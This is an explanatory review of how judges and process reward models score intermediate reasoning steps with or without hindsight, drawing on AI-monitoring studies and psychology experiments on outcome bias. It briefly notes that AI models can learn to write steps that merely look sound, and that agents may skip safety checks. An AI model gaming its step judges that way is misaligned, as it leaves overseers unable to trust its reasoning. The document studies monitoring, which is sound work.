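# Hindsight versus Prospective Judgment of Intermediate Reasoning Steps

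## What a judge of a reasoning step may know

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, usually work through a hard problem in writing before they answer it. This writing is called a reasoning trace. It runs from the problem to a final answer or, when the model acts as an agent that calls tools and changes things in the world, from the start of a task to its end. A step is one unit of the trace. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that researchers often divide traces by simple rules, such as at every sentence or blank line, so one step may hold a single multiplication and another several lines of a proof.

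An overseer, either a person or another model, checks the trace. Developers use its verdicts to pick the best of several candidate solutions, to reward a model during training, to steer a search while a solution is incomplete, or to stop an agent before it does harm. In each case, they must decide how much the overseer may know. A prospective judgment of a step uses only the prefix, meaning the problem and all steps up to and including the one being judged. A hindsight judgment also uses the later steps, the final answer or the known result.

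### Scoring answers and scoring steps

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on mathematics, where final answers are easy to mark. A reward model learns to score another model's work. An outcome reward model learns from the final result alone, while a process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on each step and scores each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school problems, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared them on harder ones. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to get the probability that a solution was free of error. For agents, the steps can be tool calls or turns in a dialogue.

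Judges score individual steps because invalid reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. In *ProcessBench*, a collection of solutions in which experts marked the first error, Lee and Hockenmaier report that the share of correct-answer traces with invalid reasoning reaches 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives a trivial example in which a solver finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the problem asks only for the absolute value of x.

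Others are harder to spot. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 model-written solutions to difficult physics questions and found 24 that combined a correct answer with a false step. In most, the error did little damage because a later step corrected it, it concerned a side issue, or the answer happened not to depend on it. In two, the argument for the answer failed outright. One of these questions asked whether a mute on the bridge moves a violin's resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but it reasoned from the fall in amplitude rather than from the mute's added mass, which is what lowers the frequency.

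The name "process reward model" covers two different instruments, as Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, point out. Some PRMs estimate whether a step is correct. Others estimate the chance that the trace will end well from here, which can be written

q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t).

Nobody can observe q_t directly, so researchers estimate it with rollouts, which are continuations sampled from a prefix. A model finishes the solution N times from the same prefix, and if K attempts reach the correct answer, the estimate is K/N. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stresses how noisy this estimate is. Its training data used 16 rollouts per prefix, which gives a standard error of 12.5 percentage points if the true chance of success is one half.

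### Four views of the same step

A judge of a step can have any of four views.

- The prefix only. Standard PRMs work this way by construction: they read from left to right, so the score at step t cannot depend on anything after it. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of verdicts on agents, gives its model judge the information the agent had at that step, plus the agent's output, and nothing later.
- The full trace. The judge also has the later steps and the trace's own final answer, which nobody has confirmed. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward model that reads the entire response before it labels any step.
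- The full trace plus a reference answer (the known correct answer) or a pass/fail verdict. Human labellers have often worked like this. Uesato and colleagues gave theirs a reference solution, and the screen that Lightman and colleagues built for theirs displayed the correct answer beside the problem.
- Sampled continuations of the prefix, in place of the one that occurred. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, had a model complete the solution several times from each step and defined the step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer.

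Judging a step by sampled continuations uses hindsight about the problem but not about the trace. Whoever marks the rollouts needs the reference answer, but the judge never learns how the actual trace ended.

A judge may also see only the task and the final answer. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests such a judge on customer-support agents. The judge's answer form has no field for the step that failed, because the judge cannot see the steps.

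### Validity, usefulness and soundness

Which view is best depends on the question, and there are at least three questions to ask about a step.

A step is valid if it is correct and follows from what came before it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) calls a step erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. It applies the label to the whole prefix, because steps built on an error inherit it, and it is then unclear what it would mean for them to be correct. Many datasets record only the first error for the same reason. Yeadon and colleagues asked for the earliest false claim even if the trace later corrected it, but they did not count trying an approach and dropping it as an error. Under any of these definitions, the prefix determines whether a step is valid, and later steps cannot change that, though they may help a judge notice an error.

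A step's usefulness is how much it changes the chance of reaching a correct final result. In the notation above, this is q_t − q_(t−1), the chance after the step minus the chance before it. Because these chances depend on all the ways the reasoning could continue, rollouts are the natural way to measure usefulness. The ending that actually occurred is only one sample. Usefulness also depends on who continues from the step, since a hint that a strong solver can use may do nothing for a weak one.

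A step is sound if it was a good choice given the information available when it was taken. For example, an agent looking for a software bug may sensibly start with the most recently changed file, even if it finds nothing there. A judge of soundness should ignore the later steps, since they were not available when the step was chosen. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) gives its judge the goal, the available tools and the initial plan, and instructs it to rate how promising the plan looked at the outset, regardless of how the run turned out.

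In practice researchers often mix the three. Uesato and colleagues told annotators to look for a "major mistake", meaning a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The first half of that definition concerns validity and the second comes closer to usefulness. Lightman and colleagues' labels also mix the two. A negative label meant that a step was incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral one could mean that it was technically valid but a poor suggestion.

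### A right answer from two wrong steps

Take the problem 16 × 25, whose answer is 400. A trace splits 25 into 20 and 5 and runs as follows.

1. 16 × 20 = 320
2. 16 × 5 = 90
3. 320 + 90 = 400

Step 2 is false because 16 × 5 is 80, and step 3 is false because 320 + 90 is 410. The first error adds 10 and the second subtracts it, so the trace ends on the right answer.

A judge that sees only the prefix has the problem and steps 1 and 2, which is enough to catch the error. It can multiply 16 by 5 and compare the result with the 90 in step 2, and it can't see a correct final answer that might lead it to excuse the mistake. But it may still accept the step if it reads for plausibility instead of redoing the multiplication, because the split into 20 and 5 is the right method, step 1 is correct, and step 2 is the natural next move. It also can't see any later steps that might alert it to the error.

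The full trace contains a further warning, since anyone who checks step 3 will find that the sum fails and may look back. But everything fits if 90 is replaced with 80, so the judge may treat the 90 as a misprint. It may also confirm that 16 × 25 is 400 and stop looking, or blame step 3 alone, where the arithmetic is most visibly wrong.

A judge given the reference answer knows for certain that 400 is right, and is more tempted to overlook the false step. In general, a correct answer is evidence of sound reasoning. Of the 154 physics solutions with correct answers that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, 130 had no error. In this example, though, that evidence is misleading. Yeadon and colleagues also measured how learning the answer changes a judge's verdict. Monitor models first gave a verdict without the answer, then learned the true answer and could revise. On traces with a false step but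 a correct answer, the monitors withdrew correct alarms about 19 percentage points more often after learning the answer than when merely invited to reconsider.

For sampled continuations, suppose a model continues from step 2 eight times. Six times it adds 320 and 90 and ends on 410. Twice it corrects the slip, or recalls the product, and ends on 400. The estimated chance of success from step 2 is therefore 2/8, or 0.25. Nearly every continuation from step 1 would have succeeded, so step 2 cut the chance of success from almost 1 to about a quarter, and its usefulness is strongly negative even though this particular trace ended well. A rule that accepts any step from which some continuation succeeds would pass step 2 because of the two recoveries. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a basic weakness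 of using continuations to test correctness, because the completing model can reach a right answer from a wrong step, or the reverse.

So step 2 is invalid and hurts on average, but it is sound, because multiplying 16 by 5 was the right thing to do next and only the execution was wrong. If someone asks a judge whether the step was "good" without saying in which sense, the judge could answer yes or no, and the person couldn't tell which sense the judge had used.

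### A step that makes sense only later

One proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees begins by drawing a line through one corner, parallel to the opposite side. A judge who sees only the prefix can confirm that such a line exists, so the step is valid, but nothing so far explains its purpose. A labeller might well mark it neutral. The proof later uses the line to copy the triangle's other two angles to either side of the angle at that corner, where the three together make a straight line.

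A judge who sees the full trace can tell what purpose the line serves. A verdict from rollouts would depend on the model completing the proof, since a model that has learned the proof will finish it from there, while another may never use the line again. Seeing the later steps changes what a judge can say about the step's usefulness but doesn't affect its validity. Soundness is harder to settle, because the solver may have seen the point of the line at once, as a geometer would, or drawn it at random and been lucky, and the trace may not record which happened.

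In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that validity itself can depend on later steps. They use this to justify a reward model that also reads the trace from the end backwards. In their example, a sequence starts at 1, and each term is twice the previous one plus one. Step 1 correctly computes the next terms as 3, 7 and 15. Step 2 conjectures that the nth term is 2n − 1, and later steps "prove" this with a faulty induction. An ordinary PRM gave the conjecture a score of 1.00, and one reading backwards gave it 0.29. The backward score is clearly better, but the example doesn't support the argument, because the conjecture can be refuted without the later steps. The formula gives 5 for n = 3, and step 1 has already found 7.

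### What hindsight can cost

Later information may still make a judge more accurate in practice, as it did there. Three costs count against any such gain.

One risk of showing a judge the outcome is outcome bias, the tendency to rate equally good decisions differently because of how they turned out. (The related hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was.) Judgments of whether a step was sound are the most vulnerable to outcome bias. An agent that skips a safety check looks efficient if nothing goes wrong, while one that takes a reasonable risk looks careless if it fails. A developer who trains on these judgments therefore rewards the agent for luck.

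Label leakage occurs when a judge's input contains information that reveals the expected verdict without any check of the step. In tests by Yeadon and colleagues, giving monitors a certified answer raised their mean balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed traces flagged and the share of clean traces passed, so guessing earns 0.5. A rule that ignores the reasoning and flags a trace exactly when its final answer differs from the reference scores 0.888, even though it would pass the 16 × 25 trace and every other trace with a correct answer and a false step. Leakage can also enter through training data. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) trains a model to judge an agent's action before the agent carries it out. The judge that screens its training examples sees the complete run, so it has to check that the written rationale for each label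 uses nothing from after the action.

The remaining drawback is that judging a full trace rules out early intervention, because the trace does not exist until the run is over. The delay is harmless for a written sum, but an agent that refunds a customer without confirming eligibility, one of the failures on the *trajectory-judge* list, has already paid out the money by then. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) adds that for tool-using agents, one incorrect step can compromise what follows even when the final answer happens to be correct. Datasets for judges that must act in time therefore exclude future events from the start. In *StepSafe* (2026), one model proposes a label for each step from the visible prefix, a second model checks it against the same prefix, and an automatic filter rejects any label that refers to a future event.

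## What later information can add in theory

A result is evidence about a step if it tends to come out differently after good steps than after bad ones. How much it adds depends on how strongly the step affects the result and on what the judge already knows.

### Learning from failure and success

Suppose that 20% of steps of a given kind are unsound, and that the trace fails after 70% of the unsound steps and 30% of the sound ones. Some sound steps precede failure because good choices sometimes end badly, and some unsound steps precede success because later steps sometimes rescue bad ones. Of 1,000 such steps, 200 are unsound, and 140 of those are followed by failure, as are 240 of the 800 sound steps. If a judge learns only that the trace failed, the probability that the step was unsound rises from 20% to 37% (140 of 380). If the judge learns only that the trace succeeded, it falls to 10%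 (60 of 620).

Failure nearly doubles the chance that the step was unsound, but the step is still more likely to be sound. A judge who called the step unsound after every failure would be wrong in 63% of those cases.

Now add a reader who examines the step without knowing the result, and who flags 90% of unsound steps and 10% of sound ones.

| What the judge knows | Unsound steps | Sound steps | Chance the step is unsound |
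|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Failure | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| Success | 60 | 560 | 10% |
| Flag | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Flag and failure | 126 | 24 | 84% |
| Flag and success | 54 | 56 | 49% |
| No flag, failure | 14 | 216 | 6% |
| No flag, success | 6 | 504 | 1% |

Knowing the result greatly changes the probability that a flagged step is unsound, but it hardly improves the verdicts. With the flag alone, a judge that calls a step unsound whenever this probability exceeds one half makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 steps, calling 80 sound steps unsound and missing 20 unsound ones. If the judge also knows the result, it calls the flagged steps that ended in success sound and makes 98 mistakes. The result helps more in deciding which steps to recheck. A reviewer with time to recheck 150 steps would find about 104 unsound ones by picking at random from the flagged steps, and 126 by picking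 the flagged steps that ended in failure.

These figures assume that the flag and the result are independent given the step's soundness. Among sound steps, those the reader flags must end in failure as often as those the reader passes, and the same must hold among unsound steps. Hard problems can break this assumption because they both confuse the reader and make traces fail. If 60% of the wrongly flagged sound steps ended in failure, instead of 30%, the probability that a step is unsound given a flag and a failure would be 72% instead of 84%. The assumption is violated more severely when the reader has already seen the result, because the result has then influenced the flag, and a judge who combines the two counts the result twice.

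The failure rates in the example also favor hindsight. In a long agent run, one step among dozens may barely affect the result. If runs failed 52% of the time after an unsound step and 48% of the time after a sound one, a failure would raise the chance that the step was unsound only from 20% to 21%.

### When judging by results is justified

Whether a reasoning step was sound depends only on the information available at the time. A reader who has all of that information and can work out what follows from it already knows for certain whether the step was sound, so a later result can't change their judgment. A result can help only readers who lack some of the information or can't work out all of its implications.

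Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, sort information by who has it. Actor Information is known only to the decision maker at the time, Judge Information only to the judge afterwards, and Joint Information to both. The outcome is Judge Information, but it can be evidence about Actor Information. If a disaster happened, a judge who doesn't know what odds the decision maker saw may reasonably suppose that it had looked more likely beforehand than if it hadn't happened. When only the outcome is known, as may be the case just after a space-shuttle accident, it is reasonable to guess at first that the decision was bad. They think judging by outcomes is especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. They argue that the outcome should play no part once everything relevant is Joint Information.

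Outcomes can also improve the odds used for similar decisions in future, just as drawing cards from an unknown deck helps someone estimate its share of red cards. A developer who sees a thousand runs in which an agent began by opening the most recently changed file learns how often that works. The developer can then hold the next such choice to a higher standard, but the earlier ones were no less sound for being made without this knowledge.

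Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging decisions by their outcomes is justified, and criticised research on the practice for failing to establish that it is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism rests on "a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent", the fallacy of arguing that bad decisions lead to bad outcomes, this outcome was bad, and so the decision was bad. The reply is fair as a warning against certainty, since the step in the example above is probably sound even after a failure. But the failure raises the chance that the step is unsound from 20% to 37%, so a judge who ignored it would be discarding evidence. Lipshitz also held that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias. Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013), in *The outcome effect*, a review of accounting research,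 ask how evaluators can keep the relevant information in outcomes without misusing it.

Written reasoning fits this scheme awkwardly because the prefix determines whether a mathematical step is valid, so a result can reveal little Actor Information. A wrong final answer is a good reason to reread the trace, since it shows that there is an error somewhere, but it doesn't show where. Agents are closer to Baron and Hershey's cases, because an agent may have acted on a web page or a tool's reply that the judge never sees.

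### The informativeness principle

Economists have studied a related problem in contracts. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) considered an employer who pays an agent whose actions affect the chances of different outcomes but cannot be observed by the employer. He derived a necessary and sufficient condition for additional, imperfect information to improve on a contract based on the payoff alone. The result became known as the informativeness principle. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) states it as the principle that a contract should include every signal that is informative about the agent's effort.

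Let x be the payoff, y the further signal and a the agent's action. The signal y is worthless if x is a sufficient statistic for the pair, which means that their joint probability splits into two factors:

f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x | a)

Only the second factor contains the action, and y doesn't appear in it. Once x is known, y varies for reasons unrelated to the action, as when y equals x plus random noise.

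The same condition applies to a judged step if x is the reader's verdict and y is the final result. The result adds information unless the verdict already captures everything the result could reveal about the step. In the worked example, the verdict leaves some of this out, so learning the result moves the chance from 69% to either 84% or 49%.

The principle has several limits as advice on how to judge steps, though. One is that it shows that a signal has some value, but not how much. The argument works even for poor signals because making pay depend very slightly on y adds almost no risk for the agent, so the gain in incentives outweighs the added risk. That gain may still be tiny, like the two mistakes in 1,000 above.

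The economic argument also depends on the agent being risk averse. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring the agent's action when the agent is risk neutral, or when it is certain afterwards how the action relates to the payoff. It isn't clear what corresponds to risk aversion in a language model under training. The nearest counterpart is probably noise in the training signal, which slows learning.

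Holmstrom's condition also relies on the first-order approach, which checks only that the agent would not gain from a small change in effort. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* gives a new condition for cases where that approach fails. In those cases, the agent may be tempted by a large change, such as doing no work at all, so a signal that detects only small changes can be worthless.

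Performance measures can also be less useful when the agent can shape them. If an agent can fine-tune the joint distribution of all the measures, a measure is valuable only if it improves inferences about the outcome the principal cares about. If the contract can depend on that outcome directly, the other measures add nothing. This weakens the case for judging steps, since a model that learns to write steps that look sound makes judgments of those steps less informative.

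Finally, the principal in these models decides in advance how much weight to give each signal. A person or language model reading a trace has no such formula, so useful evidence can make their verdicts worse. For example, a judge that treated success as proof of soundness would clear 54 of the 180 unsound steps that the reader had correctly flagged.

### Credit for a single step

Judging a step's usefulness raises a different problem, known as credit assignment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by making the actions that lead to good results more likely, which requires estimating how much each action contributed.

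Here s is the prefix before the step, and a is the step itself, which this literature calls an action. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives the standard definitions. The value of the prefix, V(s), is the average result over everything the model might do from s. The value of the action, Q(s, a), is the average result if the model takes a and then continues as usual. The advantage is the difference, Q(s, a) − V(s). If the result is pass or fail, both values are chances of success, and for written reasoning the advantage is the usefulness q_t − q_(t−1) defined earlier.

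These are prospective quantities, and the result of a single trace is a very noisy estimate of them. If one action succeeds 55% of the time and another 45%, the expected gap between their observed success rates reaches twice its standard error only after about 200 results for each action.

A single result also doesn't show which steps in its trace were good or bad. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup where agents averaged about 64 turns. If every turn receives the same credit, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

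### The hindsight ratio

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turned the usual question round. Instead of asking how likely a result is after an action, they asked how likely the action was, given what followed. They worked with later states and total rewards. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, write out the version for success or failure. It starts from Bayes' rule:

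P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

Dividing both sides by P(a | s) gives the hindsight ratio:

P(a | s, success) / P(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The left side compares how common the action is among successful traces with how common it is overall. The right side is Q(s, a)/V(s), the chance of success with the action divided by the chance before it. A ratio of 1 means the action made no difference, and a higher ratio means it helped.

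Suppose a model is equally likely to take either of two actions, one that succeeds 80% of the time and one that succeeds 20% of the time. Its overall chance of success is 50%. The better action appears in 80% of the successes but only 50% of all attempts, so its ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The worse action's ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying each ratio by the overall chance of 0.5 gives 0.8 and 0.2, the chances of success that a forecaster would have wanted to know before the action.

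Hindsight used correctly therefore estimates a prospective quantity, how likely a step was to help, rather than whether it turned out well. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' general theorem, the average is over all traces from s, including those in which the model took a different action, so a single trace can inform the estimates for every available action.

To estimate the ratio, a judge has to compare how often a step appears in successful and failed traces. If nearly all traces of both kinds begin by restating the problem, the ratio for that step is close to 1 and the restatement deserves no credit. A judge who sees only one success and looks for the steps that "led to" it doesn't know how often those steps also appear in failures.

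For a plain pass/fail result, the ratio by itself adds no information beyond direct counting. In 1,000 traces of the example, 500 take the better action and 400 of those succeed. Direct counting estimates that action's chance of success as 400/500, or 0.8, and the ratio, built from the same counts, gives exactly the same value. Any gain has to come from using more of the trace than its final result, or from a good model of where each action leads.

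Harutyunyan and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. In one task, the first choice determined the last reward, with random rewards in between. The method that used later states held up best as the noise increased. The method that used only the total reward did about as well as the standard method, because it had to model all the noise. In another task, the agent could not see which state it had reached, so the method that used later states had no useful information, but the method that used total reward still beat the standard one.

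Using this ratio in practice requires estimating the numerator, the probability of the action given success. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained a model to predict it. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead show the language model the successful outcome and measure how probable the action then becomes.

Even an exact ratio can mislead if s leaves out something that influenced both the action and the result. Zhang proves this with a small example in which a hidden condition is on or off with equal probability. The agent takes action 1 when it is on and action 0 when it is off, the visible history is always the same, and every run succeeds. Both actions have a ratio of 1, so neither seems to matter. But the logs don't show what would have happened had the agent taken action 0 with the condition on, or action 1 with it off. If the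 first would have failed and the second succeeded, action 1 is better by 50 percentage points on average. If those outcomes were reversed, action 1 is worse by the same amount. The logs are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can determine whether action 1 deserves positive or negative credit.

The remedy is to restore the same state and run both actions from it, as rollouts do. This is fairly easy for written reasoning, where the visible text largely determines what can follow. It is harder for an agent, because feeding the old text back into the model doesn't restore the database or website the agent was working on.

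### Later events that reveal the action

Later information can also help separate skill from luck. A common training method, the policy gradient, makes an action more likely in proportion to the result minus a baseline. The baseline is usually V(s), the result expected before the action. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) studied "future-conditional" baselines, which also use what happened after the action.

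In their example, Alice joins a football game with strangers and plays badly, but her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent and they win. An ordinary baseline assumes a teammate of average strength and a 50% chance of winning, so the victory reinforces everything Alice did, including her mistakes. A baseline that accounts for Megan's strength puts the chance of winning much higher, so Alice gets almost no credit for the win. Including Megan's strength is legitimate because Alice's actions did not affect it.

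In general, later information used in a baseline must be independent of the action, given s. Mesnard and colleagues prove that such a baseline leaves the average training signal unbiased, and that the variance of the result minus the baseline is no higher than with V(s) as the baseline.

The two actions from the previous example show both the benefit and the danger of using later information. Suppose a website is fast in half of the runs and slow in the rest, whatever the agent does. The better action succeeds in all fast runs and 60% of slow ones. The worse action succeeds in 40% of fast runs and no slow ones, so the overall success rates are still 80% and 20%. A baseline that accounts for the website's speed is 0.7 for fast runs and 0.3 for slow ones. The better action still earns an average credit of 0.3, as it did with the ordinary baseline of 0.5, but the variance of credit across both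 actions falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

Suppose the baseline instead uses an error message that appears after 90% of the worse actions and 10% of the better ones, and is otherwise unrelated to the result. The baseline is then 0.26 when the message appears and 0.74 when it doesn't. The average credit for the better action drops from 0.30 to 0.11 because the message is usually absent after that action, and its absence raises the baseline by indicating that the agent probably chose well. If the later event identified the action with certainty, the credit would be zero for both actions and the agent would learn nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, since every result appears to be due to chance.

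They also give a correction for when independence fails, which multiplies the baseline by P(a | s) / P(a | s, later information). In the error-message example, this restores the average credit of 0.30, but it multiplies the baseline by 5 in the rare runs where the message follows the better action. Such large weights can make the estimate noisier than the ordinary one. The correction also fails if the later information rules out an action the agent could have taken.

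Most of what follows a step in a reasoning trace fails the independence condition, because later steps build on earlier ones. If a solver later retracts a step, the retraction depends on that step, which makes it good evidence that the step was wrong but also means it can't be used to adjust for luck. By contrast, a website outage that the agent did not cause can help explain a failure but is not evidence of a bad choice.

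Mesnard and colleagues trained one network to extract information from the whole run and a second to guess the agent's action from that information. They penalized the first network whenever its information helped the second one guess. In their test task, the agent had to match a number, received a reward blurred by random noise, and then saw feedback that mixed its own action with the noise. As the noise grew, ordinary training deteriorated badly, while their method was mostly unaffected. With very little noise, however, their method did worse, because some information about the action still leaked through and the method attributed to chance what the agent had caused. Weakening the penalty sharply reduced performance. A person or language model that reads a finished trace together with its result has no comparable safeguard.

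## Experiments on people who knew the outcome

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people judge a past situation once they know how it ended. In a typical experiment, everyone reads the same account, but some readers learn one ending and others learn a different one or none. Researchers assign readers to these groups at random, so if the groups judge the situation differently, the ending is the likely cause.

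These experiments measure two biases that can lead to the same judgment. Suppose a patient dies in an operation that carried an 8% risk of death. A reviewer with hindsight bias believes death looked more likely than 8% beforehand, and may blame the doctor for recommending the operation. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts the 8% but still thinks worse of the decision because the patient died. Baron and Hershey noted that the two biases can combine in practice, so they told participants the probabilities to isolate outcome bias.

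*Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (Groß and Bayen, 2021) distinguishes three forms of hindsight bias: people misremember their own forecasts as closer to what happened, see the outcome as more inevitable than it was, and believe they foresaw it. These don't always occur together. In an experiment that the paper describes, people who suffered a fictitious loss on a risky stock rated the loss as less foreseeable afterwards than beforehand. Someone who reviews another person's reasoning has usually made no forecast to misremember, so inevitability and foreseeability matter more in such reviews.

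### How likely the outcome seemed

Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel 150-word accounts of little-known events. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible endings. One group of students learned no ending. Each of the other four groups read one of the endings as a final sentence stating what had happened, so three of those four groups learned something false. All the students then divided 100% among the four endings in the light of the account. For the war, they gave these average probabilities:

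| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six such comparisons on four events, which gave 24 tests of whether reporting an ending raised the probability people gave it. It did every time, by 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Learning that something had happened about doubled the odds people gave it.

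The rise alone doesn't prove a bias. Learning how a war ended teaches people something about wars of that kind, and Fischhoff granted that the students might simply have been revising their views. Two further experiments made this explanation much less plausible. In one, students who knew an ending had to answer as if they didn't. Their estimates still averaged 9.2 points higher than those of uninformed students, not significantly less than the original gap of 10.8. In the other, students who knew the ending had to guess the answers of students elsewhere who didn't, and the gap was 8.7 points. The right answer in both tasks was what uninformed people say, so anything the students had learned from the ending was irrelevant.

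The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of each statement in the account on a seven-point scale. One statement said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won gave it an average of 5.78, compared with 4.11 from those who believed the Gurkas had won and 4.28 from uninformed students. The same pattern appeared when Fischhoff asked students to ignore the ending. He suggested that people fit a known ending into everything else they know about an event so quickly that they don't notice any change. They may also reason backwards from the ending, as if solving a maze from the exit, and so miss the places where someone starting at the entrance could have gone wrong.

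Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two failures and one success. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the ending. One of the failures, from 2025, concluded that the original had low replicability. However, *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, cites two analyses that pooled 122 and 95 studies of hindsight bias, and the first concluded that the bias occurs under some conditions. The evidence for the bias therefore doesn't depend on Fischhoff's materials, but his figure of 10.8 points is a poor guide to its size elsewhere.

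### How good the decision seemed

In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average after the success and −0.05 after the death.

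Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points, a standardised effect size of about 0.90 (the average difference divided by its spread). The design probably understated the bias, because each student rated both versions of a case. Students gave both versions the same rating in 46% of the pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

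Readers of medical stories may not know everything the physician knew, so a later experiment used gambles and told participants that a fair roulette wheel determined every result. In one case, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his decision 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 if he gambled and won, and −6.5 if he gambled and lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he took the $200. They rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

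In the most informative experiment, the better decision led to the worse outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other, the mystery deck, had an unknown mix. In two of the conditions, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching was sensible if the first card was black, because a black card suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red ones. If the first card was red, there was good reason to stay. So the classmate who lost both draws had decided better than the one who won both. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became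 less willing. The rest did not change.

Baron and Hershey suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments it seems to confirm. A death in surgery, for example, would make the risk of death seem more important. To test this, they asked participants to rate the importance of arguments for and against each decision. The ratings shifted with the outcome when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had decided or when the decision concerned a diagnostic test, so shifts in attention can explain only part of the bias. Some participants' comments suggested another cause, the belief that good luck is a lasting personal trait.

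### Whether people think outcomes should count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants in their first experiment whether they should take the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven still rated successes significantly higher, and so did all four who said that the outcome had not influenced them. In a later experiment, 29 of 33 participants said that the outcome should not affect their ratings of a decision, and those 29 also showed the bias. Baron and Hershey concluded that people make this error even though they themselves recognise it as an error.

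A much larger replication supports the bias but not this explanation of it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) set their hypotheses and analyses in advance and analysed responses from 692 participants recruited online. Each read only one version of the bypass case. When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, an effect size of 1.10. When the patient had made it, the ratings were 1.76 and 0.90, an effect size of 0.77. The original effect sizes for these cases were 0.53 and 0.21, but the comparison is rough because the designs differ. The effect may have grown because each participant saw only one outcome and so couldn't notice that the decision was the same in both versions.

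The participants also answered, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), whether they should take the outcome into account. The averages in the four groups ranged from 4.13 to 4.49. Only 44 people chose 1 or 2, and they still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), an effect size of 0.64. The outcome therefore influenced even people who disapproved of using it. But most participants thought the outcome was a proper basis for judging the decision, so they weren't breaking a rule they accepted.

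The order of the questions may explain some of this disagreement. Aiyer and colleagues asked about the principle just after participants had rated one case, and people may have endorsed what they had just done. Baron and Hershey's students had first worked through many cases, some identical except for the outcome, which makes it easier to see that the outcome is irrelevant. Whatever the reason, people who recruit reviewers can't assume that the reviewers already consider the outcome irrelevant. The replication also can't show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them, because no group rated the decision without knowing the outcome.

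### Whether people can set the result aside

Fischhoff's students could not ignore an outcome when he told them to. The main theories of hindsight bias explain this by supposing that learning the outcome permanently changes a person's memory of the situation. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) tested that idea by reversing the usual order of the questions.

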